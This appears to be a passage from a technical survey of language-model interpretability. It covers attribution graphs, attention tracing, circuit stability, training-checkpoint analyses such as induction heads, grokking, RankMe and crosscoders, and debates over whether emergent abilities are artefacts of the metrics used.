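Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model without error terms or frozen attention, on prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test is demanding because it excludes easy tokens and lets errors accumulate from layer to layer, but it also shows how much the graphs rely on error terms to match the original model's output exactly.

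In one example graph, for a sentence that ends in "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced to the prompt through features. The other 39% came from error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. With separate transcoders for each layer, the traceable share was only 37%. Error nodes can make up much more of the graph when the text is unfamiliar. When Haiku refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

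Cross-layer features also make paths shorter. For an analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features, compared with 3.7 with separate transcoders. With separate transcoders, seven Copenhagen features activated one another in sequence, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides those steps if the original model goes through them.

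To see whether the edges predict real effects, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. The researchers also compared the effects of the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers, so long chains of features are less certain than single steps.

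Graphs also omit inactive features, even though the suppression of a feature can be decisive. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. The Dallas and rabbit graphs are therefore not a reliable guide to what a new user will get.

### Tracing attention

A more basic problem is that, with attention frozen, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the original graph only linked "Sally" to "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it traced the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

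The most important improvement since then comes from Kamath and colleagues, who combine the feature pairs that contribute to an attention score with head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge. Head loadings are hard to compute for edges that span many layers. With 12 heads and the residual stream, each layer has 13 possible steps, so there are 13⁵, or 371,293, routes across five layers, even before counting token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by using sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream at every layer, so each edge covers only one layer. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may be accurate only very close to the prompt being studied.

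In the multiple-choice question, the method showed that the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to A or C switched the model's choice to that option. Error nodes still obscured much of how the model computed the feature.

With this method, the researchers also found that when Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. They had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model first worked out the sum. The original graphs could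 not have shown this, because the main difference between a match and a mismatch was which heads carried the information.

Others have tried to make attention itself easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few readable components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. In GPT-2, explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. However, the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

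A graph can also explain something other than the next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from the score of a probe that detects a concept in the residual stream. This approach could be useful when the concept never appears in the output.

### Graphs without learned features

The LM Transparency Tool of Tufanov and colleagues builds its graph without transcoders. It starts from the final state at one position, estimates which attention connections and MLPs contributed most to it, and repeats this for each earlier state it keeps.

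| | Attribution graph | LM Transparency Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Features, prompt tokens, errors, possible answers | Residual-stream states before and after each block |
| Edges | Influence, positive or negative | Size of contribution, without a sign |
| Preparation | Training a transcoder, an estimated 210 GPU hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for one with 9 billion | None |
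| Meaning of a node | Labels, mostly by hand | Top tokens according to the logit lens |

The tool's graph shows where information travelled, but the user has to click on a state or component to see what it might contain. In one example, OPT-125m has to complete the closing year of a war that began in 1732, and clicking on the MLP in layer 10 shows that it promotes numbers above 32. The tool also lists the neurons that contributed most to a step, which may differ from the most active ones, and shows a map of each head's contributions next to its attention map. Tufanov and colleagues say the tool is about 100 times faster than typical methods that replace activations one by one. For a first look at an unfamiliar model, that speed may matter more than labelled features. Like the original attribution graphs, the tool doesn't show why a head attended to a token.

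Neurons are a compromise between the two approaches. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons whose weak activations were set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a less clear result with a different attribution method. With 10 to 100 active units, the published Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the computation unexplained than neurons did, but another common type of transcoder did not. The paper's subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". This fits the recent return to neurons, and it means researchers can make useful graphs without first training a transcoder.

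### Would other inputs give the same circuit?

An attribution graph explains how a model handles one prompt, but readers may assume the model handles all similar prompts the same way. Two studies tested a related assumption for circuits of attention heads and MLPs, which researchers usually extract from a whole dataset.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small affects the output by replacing its activation with one from an altered prompt. Even when calculated exactly, a connection's effect varied across inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

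This variation carries over to the circuits. When the researchers redrew the dataset at random and repeated the extraction, the average overlap between circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an overlap of 0.80. Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about comparing years, two choices of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in a Llama model, with only three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086. Despite this difference, the two circuits fit the full model's behaviour about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of inputs.

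In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether such differences mean that the model works differently. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three fresh samples per model from each of five word sets (four frequency ranges and a mixed control).

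In the largest model, the three circuits from the same frequency range shared only 21 to 27% of their edges, but across the models, a circuit did about as well on data from another sample as on its own. Circuits for rarer words were somewhat larger in all but the smallest model, but this is weak evidence of a special mechanism for rare words. When the researchers added the edges found for only one frequency range to a shared core, accuracy on the other ranges rose almost as much as on that range (97% as much in the largest model). In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The choice of inputs thus affected which edges the method selected, but there was little sign that it changed the mechanism.

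The result comes from one simple task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features behave the same way. Comparing attribution graphs also requires care, because two graphs can have different nodes even where the model is doing the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features.

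## Following a capability through training checkpoints

The displays described so far mostly show a finished model. To find out when a behaviour formed, researchers repeat one measurement across a series of checkpoints and plot the results against the training step, or turn the images into an animation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes developmental interpretability as the study of how mechanisms form, evolve and stabilise during training. This research relies on developers publishing checkpoints of their models. Researchers often use Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, all trained on the same data in the same order.

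### The logit lens over time

LensLapse, the tool by Okada and colleagues, adds a slider that moves the whole logit lens grid through 38 checkpoints. Clicking a cell plots the probabilities of selected words at every checkpoint. Another view colours each cell by the step at which it first showed its final answer.

The table follows the last layer, and so the actual predictions, of Pythia-70M on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of".

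| Training step | Prediction after the prompt |
|---|---|
| 16 | All tokens have almost the same probability |
| 1,000 | "Tokyo" is still close to zero |
| 8,000 | "Tokyo" ranks first for the first time |
| 12,000 to 56,000 | "Tokyo" is mostly not first, and drops to 0.030 at step 32,000 |
| 143,000 | "Tokyo" is first again, at 0.082 |

"Tokyo" leads at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. Someone who compared only step 8,000 with the last step would conclude that the model had learned the fact once and kept it. The line plot also shows that the probability of "the" peaks in the middle of training and then declines. The leading word here can have a probability of less than a tenth, so a small gain by another word can change which word the cell displays.

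Other prompts show similar reversals. "Oxygen" was the top completion of "Water is made of hydrogen and" at step 8,000 but was no longer first by the end of training. Only the 160-million-parameter model ever learned to rank "Paris" first. "Paris" was its top completion at step 32,000 but had fallen to third by step 143,000. The model therefore rose above the capability threshold that Okada and colleagues see in this example, then fell back below it.

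They also inferred an order of learning from the first training step at which each correct word ranked first: code completion at step 1,000, idioms and grammatical agreement at 2,000 to 3,000, and facts at 8,000 to 32,000. The order is plausible, but it comes from a handful of prompts. "Tokyo" first reached first place at step 72,000 in the model with 14 million parameters, 8,000 in the one with 70 million and 32,000 in the one with 160 million. That range is wider than most of the differences between the categories.

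A comparison of checkpoints is only fair if everything else stays the same, including the size of the rounding errors. Okada and colleagues found that compressing the weights to 8-bit integers does more damage the longer a model has trained, because training produces outlying weights that compress badly. With the cruder of two compression methods, the compressed and uncompressed models agreed on the last layer's top word 88% of the time at step 8,000, 69% at step 64,000 and 52%, the worst case, at step 143,000. An animation made from the compressed models would therefore show a trend that partly comes from the compression. To avoid this, LensLapse stores 16-bit weights and calculates in 32 bits, which preserved every top word in their test.

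Okada and colleagues point out that exact arithmetic doesn't make the middle layers any easier to interpret. With the logit lens, a change of coordinates between two checkpoints can look like a change of prediction, just as it can between two layers.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

In one of the founding studies of this kind, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They gave every attention head an induction score much like the one in HeadVis. To measure how much each model benefited from a longer context, they compared its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th.

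Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Before this rise, models gave the typical correct token at position 500 at most 1.16 times the probability they gave the one at position 50. Afterwards, they gave it about 1.5 times the probability.

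Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also fell faster for a short time, which left a bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Single-layer models showed none of these changes, as expected, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues also plotted training as a path. They represented each checkpoint by its losses on 10,000 tokens and used PCA to reduce these vectors to two dimensions. The paths turned sharply in the same window. PCA can bend even the path of a random walk, but PCA alone is unlikely to explain these turns, because the one-layer model's path had none.

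The most specific observation came from single tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. During the window, the models got better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both changes.

Even so, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might have learned at this point to combine layers in general, which would have helped induction heads and other mechanisms form at the same time. They also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

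They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, a head no longer needs an earlier layer to identify the previous token. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In a second experiment, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. These interventions established the connection that the curves had suggested, but only for small models. The researchers did not remove induction heads from their full-scale models and describe the evidence there as correlational.

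### Progress measures for modular addition

The other founding case concerns grokking, a delayed jump in performance. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, it begins to answer new examples correctly.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

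They then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113 for the number a, and combines the angles of the two inputs. Each possible answer c receives a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct answer, but one circle separates the candidates poorly. With k = 14, the number just above the correct answer still scores 0.71. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. If all five had equal weight, their scores would add up to 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for the number above it. Removing any one key frequency from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies cut it by 70%.

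"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" identifies the key frequencies a trained network uses for modular addition, then uses them to calculate two progress measures at earlier checkpoints. These measures change more smoothly than test accuracy. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the training loss when only the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

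| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network built its method of addition gradually, over thousands of epochs in which its test results hardly changed. The results then improved suddenly during the clean-up phase, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

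Nobody could have drawn these curves during training, however, because calculating either measure requires knowing the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. They also tried measuring how unequally the weights are spread over all the frequencies, which does not require knowing the key ones. This measure rose sharply during clean-up, when test performance was already improving.

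The choice of measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a few frequencies become dominant as a model groks modular addition. In modular multiplication, a better indicator is whether the weights favour sine or cosine components.

### RankMe as an early signal

A measure that needed no knowledge of the finished mechanism would be far more useful for monitoring a training run. One candidate is RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively occupies. It starts from a matrix H with one activation vector per row. The singular values σᵢ of this matrix measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe converts them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

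pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

RankMe(H) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. Singular values of 9 and 1 give 1.38, because the activations extend mostly along one direction.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracked this number in six small transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model trained on eight tasks at once, from copying digits to multiplication, with three levels of difficulty per task. This gives 144 combinations of task, level and model, but Billa counts only about 48 as independent because the levels of a task are closely related. Billa considers a task acquired once the model's accuracy on it is at least 50% at three checkpoints in a row.

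In every case, RankMe in the last layer fell steeply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Performance on the tasks Billa classes as hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) improved only after that. In all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked, the fall was largest in the layers nearest the output. Kendiukhov describes a similar direction of development in research on factual knowledge, where the middle and deeper layers learn to retrieve a fact before the lower layers enrich their representation of it.

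Billa calls the minimum of RankMe a precursor if it comes before the model acquires the task. At the middle level of difficulty, the minimum came first for all three hard tasks in all six models. For easy tasks, the larger models showed no precursor because they learned these tasks during the collapse. Billa concludes that RankMe can indicate whether a capability is coming, but not when.

That conclusion goes further than the results allow. Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by how early the models acquired them, so hard tasks are late by definition. The collapse always happens early, but almost any event in the first thousand steps would also precede the hard tasks. For example, the learning rate finished its warm-up, or initial increase, at step 1,000 in every run, and the earliest of the 18 acquisitions at the middle level came at step 2,600. The end of warm-up therefore preceded all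 18, just as the collapse in RankMe did.

The pattern has exceptions. In another of Billa's comparisons, the precursor rate is 89% for the two models with 25 and 85 million parameters, probably because that comparison includes all three levels of difficulty. The order of events also depends partly on how one defines acquisition. If acquisition is the point where the log-probability of the correct answer is halfway to its final value, the minimum came first for only 22% of the hard tasks in the 85-million-parameter model. Billa objects, fairly, that the model can hardly do the tasks at that point.

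### Logical deduction in Pythia-2.8B

Small models trained on digits are a limited guide to language models, so Billa repeated the analysis on three Pythia models. RankMe again collapsed early, between steps 32 and 256, on all seven standard benchmarks. None of the benchmarks had a measurable precursor, and Billa classes all seven as easy for models of this size.

To find a hard task, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose a logical deduction task about putting items in order. Pythia-2.8B scored 0% on it until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe on the same prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between the recovery and the new behaviour. This seems to count up to step 50,000, when the model still scored only 24%. Counting up to the 50% score, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

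In the smaller Pythia-410M, RankMe on these prompts collapsed to 6.8, close to the larger model's 7.8, and recovered in the same way. But the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The collapse and recovery can therefore occur without the capability developing, although one hard task in two models is too little data to estimate how often they would wrongly predict it.

A simpler explanation for the collapse is that models early in training predict nearly the same thing after every prompt. In LensLapse, at step 64 of Pythia-70M, five predictions, including a comma and "the", filled 67% of all cells across 16 prompts. If a model predicts similar words after every prompt, its last-layer activations should also be similar, and RankMe should be low. The recovery would then mark the point where the model begins to distinguish between prompts. Nearly every later ability depends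 on this, so the recovery would not be a specific sign of any one of them.

Billa's second argument that the activations contain something specific to the task uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the last layer's activations. The probe could often find the correct output before the model could produce it. In the smallest model, just before it learned to copy five digits, the probe was right 81% of the time and the model 0%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the probe is scored on each token and the model only on the complete answer. If five tokens were each right 81% of the time, independently, the complete answer would be right only 35% of the time. The remaining gap suggests that the information was present before the model used it, but this gap is much smaller than the one between 81% and 0%.

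The course of RankMe itself does transfer from small models to large ones. At 71 of 72 checkpoints, the seven standard benchmarks had nearly the same order by RankMe in Pythia-160M as in Pythia-2.8B, with a rank correlation above 0.92. Researchers can therefore use a small model's training run to forecast how RankMe will develop in a larger model, and to notice when the larger run departs from the expected course.

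### The rainbow serpent and its spacing fin

RankMe reduces a whole layer to one number. Plotting thousands of points at each checkpoint instead lets researchers look for changes they had not thought to measure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads.

Their points don't represent activations. Each one stands for a token in its context and has 16 coordinates, one per head, called susceptibilities. To calculate them, the researchers make many small random changes to the model's weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. For each head C and token y, they record how two quantities vary together:

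χ = −Cov(change in overall loss caused by C, loss on y − overall loss)

If changes that damage the head also make y harder to predict than other tokens, χ is negative, and the head probably helps to predict y. If such changes make y easier to predict, χ is positive, and the head probably makes y harder to predict.

Wang and colleagues calculated these values for 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints and plotted them with UMAP, colouring each token by type, such as word ending, number or space. They call the resulting shape the rainbow serpent. It is long and thin because one direction accounts for 95 to 99% of the variance. The shape runs from tokens whose prediction most heads help to tokens whose prediction most heads hinder.

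Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent gets thicker, and the tokens that an induction head could predict move to one side. This matches earlier work, which found that the model's induction heads form at this stage. Wang and colleagues confirmed the change without UMAP by showing that, for these tokens, the share of variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The new finding is the spacing fin, a group of spaces and line breaks that sticks out from the body. Tokens further out in the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, using a mechanism that may be spread over many heads.

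A separate group in a UMAP plot could easily be an artefact, so the researchers redrew the plot with neighbour settings from 15 up to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored anything that did not appear in every version. The fin appeared in all of them. It is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which the researchers attribute to the small variance of the directions involved. More important, the average susceptibilities of spaces change with the number of spaces before them, and this result does not depend on any projection.

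It is less certain that the model is counting spaces. The fin might instead reflect predictability, since a space is much easier to predict after 40 other spaces than after a word. Researchers could test this by comparing runs of different lengths after which the next space is equally predictable, or by removing heads and checking what the model can no longer do. Wang and colleagues say they don't yet have a complete account of the mechanism.

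Three more training runs, each from a different random starting point, produced a similar serpent and fin, but the fin didn't always develop in the same way. In two of the four runs, a cluster of spaces separated from the body and later rejoined it, while in the other two it never separated. The final structure seems more reproducible than the way it develops, so an animation of one training run can mislead viewers about how such a structure has to form.

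### Matching features across checkpoints

Researchers who want to follow a single feature through training have to recognise it again at the next checkpoint. Separate sparse autoencoders don't allow this, because each learns its own dictionary, and feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in another. A crosscoder solves the problem with one list of features for several checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied the method to pretraining. For activations x_c of the same text at each checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

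f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

All checkpoints share the feature activations f, but each has its own decoder matrix W_dec,c, so a feature's direction can differ between checkpoints. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder vectors. If a feature isn't needed to reconstruct an early checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero.

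To see which features matter for a task, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if a feature were set to zero. They then express the effect at each checkpoint as a share of the total:

RelIE_c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 at three checkpoints gets the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look the same as one that helps at both.

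The main task was subject–verb agreement, as in choosing between "is" and "are". Pythia-1B improved from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens and then stayed level until the end of training, at 286 billion. The features kept changing, however:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
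| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Importance shifts from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical categories. The accuracy curve does not show the second half of this development. The researchers found a similar shift in the multilingual model BLOOM, from features for one language to features that several languages share. The overlap between languages was clearly larger at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was about the same. The overlap remained small for Hindi and Arabic, whose agreement rules are more complex.

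Dictionaries trained on random networks contain many features for single tokens. A model early in training is still close to a random network, so the direction of the change fits this finding.

Comparing three checkpoints can show that a feature mattered more at one than at another, but not when it formed. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose. They labelled the features by hand and estimated their effects from gradients instead of removing each feature. The method takes only about 12 hours on one graphics processor for three checkpoints of a model this size, so using more closely spaced checkpoints would be feasible.

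### A phase diagram of trained and untrained models

Few of these studies compare their checkpoints with a large set of networks that have learned nothing. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, made this comparison the basis of their display. It reduces the activations for a document at one layer to two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

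Here δ is the difference between the document's average activation and the average over other documents, C is the covariance matrix of the activations within the document, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. u measures how distinguishable the document is from others. d_C, like RankMe, estimates an effective number of dimensions. If a document's activations vary equally in 100 directions, with variance 1 in each, d_C is 100. In that case, if |δ|² is 10, u is 1.

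Plotting the two numbers layer by layer gives a path through the model. Song and colleagues drew these paths for eight trained models from five families and for 156 networks with random weights inside their layers. All eight trained models ended in a small central region, near u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. Most of the random networks drifted away from it. In some, the tokens of a document became nearly identical, and in others the documents became indistinguishable.

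They then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the central region rose from almost zero to a large majority. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition and compare it with grokking and the formation of induction heads. Placing it next to other events is a useful check. Pythia's 143,000 steps cover 286 billion tokens, or about 2 million tokens per step, so one can convert between the two scales:

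| Event | Model | Billions of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of RankMe on seven benchmarks | Pythia, three sizes | 0.06 to 0.5 |
| Entry into the central region | Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 to 1 |
| Agreement accuracy rises from 50% to over 90% | Pythia-1B | 0.13 to 4 |
| Induction heads form | Models of Olsson and colleagues | 2.5 to 5 |
| "Tokyo" first leads | Pythia-70M | 16 |
| Logical deduction reaches 50% | Pythia-2.8B | 286 |

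The order is only approximate because the models differ, but the entry into the central region comes well before induction heads formed in the models of Olsson and colleagues, and long before the later abilities. It is closer in time to the recovery of RankMe. Both probably reflect the network starting to treat different texts differently, rather than learning a particular skill.

Position on the diagram is also not enough to identify a trained model, because Pythia-1.4B was in the central region at step 0, before any training. Song and colleagues argue that an untrained network only passes through this region and would leave it if the network had more layers. As evidence, they estimate how much of one layer's movement on the diagram carries over to the next, which is about 29% for random networks and close to zero for trained ones. In Pythia-1.4B this figure also dropped to near zero between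 steps 256 and 512, so it distinguishes step 0 from the later checkpoints, which position alone does not. A third measure, of whether neighbouring paths converge, changed without a jump. There was no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so it is unclear whether the other two measures changed within a few steps or gradually over all 256.

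## When the jump comes from the plot

The choice of what to plot can make a gradual change look sudden, or hide a sudden one. Researchers have debated this mostly for changes that come with model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their plots, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 got almost nothing right below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA got almost nothing right below 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

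Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part in the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among models that scored close to chance. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

### All-or-nothing scores

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general argument. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. Then

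probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55. A model family that improves steadily on single tokens therefore seems to acquire the task suddenly. Billa's gap between log-probability and accuracy is a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. If errors cluster in a few answers, more answers are completely right than the formula predicts, and the curve is less steep.

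"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument on multiplication and addition with four models from the GPT-3 family. The jump disappeared when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting. Jumps could also be produced on purpose in image networks. Larger networks reconstructed images with smoothly decreasing error, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

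Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, is less conclusive. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This is strong evidence that the metrics cause the jumps only if they are much less common among the tasks that showed no jump. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that some abilities could be truly emergent.

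Some jumps remain when scores give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions tasks on the periodic table and on phonetic transcription as examples. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. BLEU, a common score for translations, gives partial credit by counting matching word sequences. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

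For many purposes, the whole answer must be correct. A ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that fails to run because of one wrong symbol. For these purposes, the rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is a real change in what the model can do. The arithmetic shows only that the change was predictable from accuracy per token.

### Axes, gaps and small test sets

Wei and colleagues plotted scores against training compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies compute by ten. A score that grows in direct proportion to compute might go from 0.5% to 5% to 50% over two such steps. This growth is a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one it stays near the bottom and then rises steeply.

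The same happens with training time. Pythia-2.8B went from 0 to 50% on Billa's logical deduction task between steps 10,000 and 143,000. This period fills 93% of a linear axis but only 22% of a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1. A linear axis instead squeezes early changes together. Pythia-1.4B's move into the central region of the phase diagram, between steps 256 and 512, would take up 0.2% of a linear axis and look instantaneous even if it was gradual.

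Gaps between measurements can also create a jump. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues tested has no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so a line between the two will look steep if their scores differ much. In other cases, gaps hide a change, such as Pythia-70M's temporary loss of "Tokyo".

A small test set can make a weak model look incapable. A model that gets half of all tokens right will get about one ten-token answer in a thousand entirely right, so on a test of 100 such questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance at arithmetic.

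### Averaging over random seeds

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, first titled "Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities"), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, differing only in the random seed. In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that succeeded and a cluster that failed, with few runs in between.

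A simple example shows what this does to a plot. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 18% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The most common score jumps between sizes 2 and 3, although the chance of success grows steadily. A researcher with a single run per size would probably see a jump too, but its position would depend on luck. The average score rises smoothly, but no run scores near 54%.

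Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in the addition task, along with one abrupt change in the distribution itself. No runs succeeded until the models had three layers or, when the researchers varied width, two attention heads per layer. They interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task, well below the size at which most runs succeed. The change with depth has to be somewhat abrupt because models can only have whole numbers of layers.

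The clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. They remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously. They also appeared in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In 80 runs, the researchers reset the model's last attention layer and its output matrix to random values and continued training on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% on MMLU and the others at 25% or more. The loss on the answers also formed clusters, but the loss on the training text did not.

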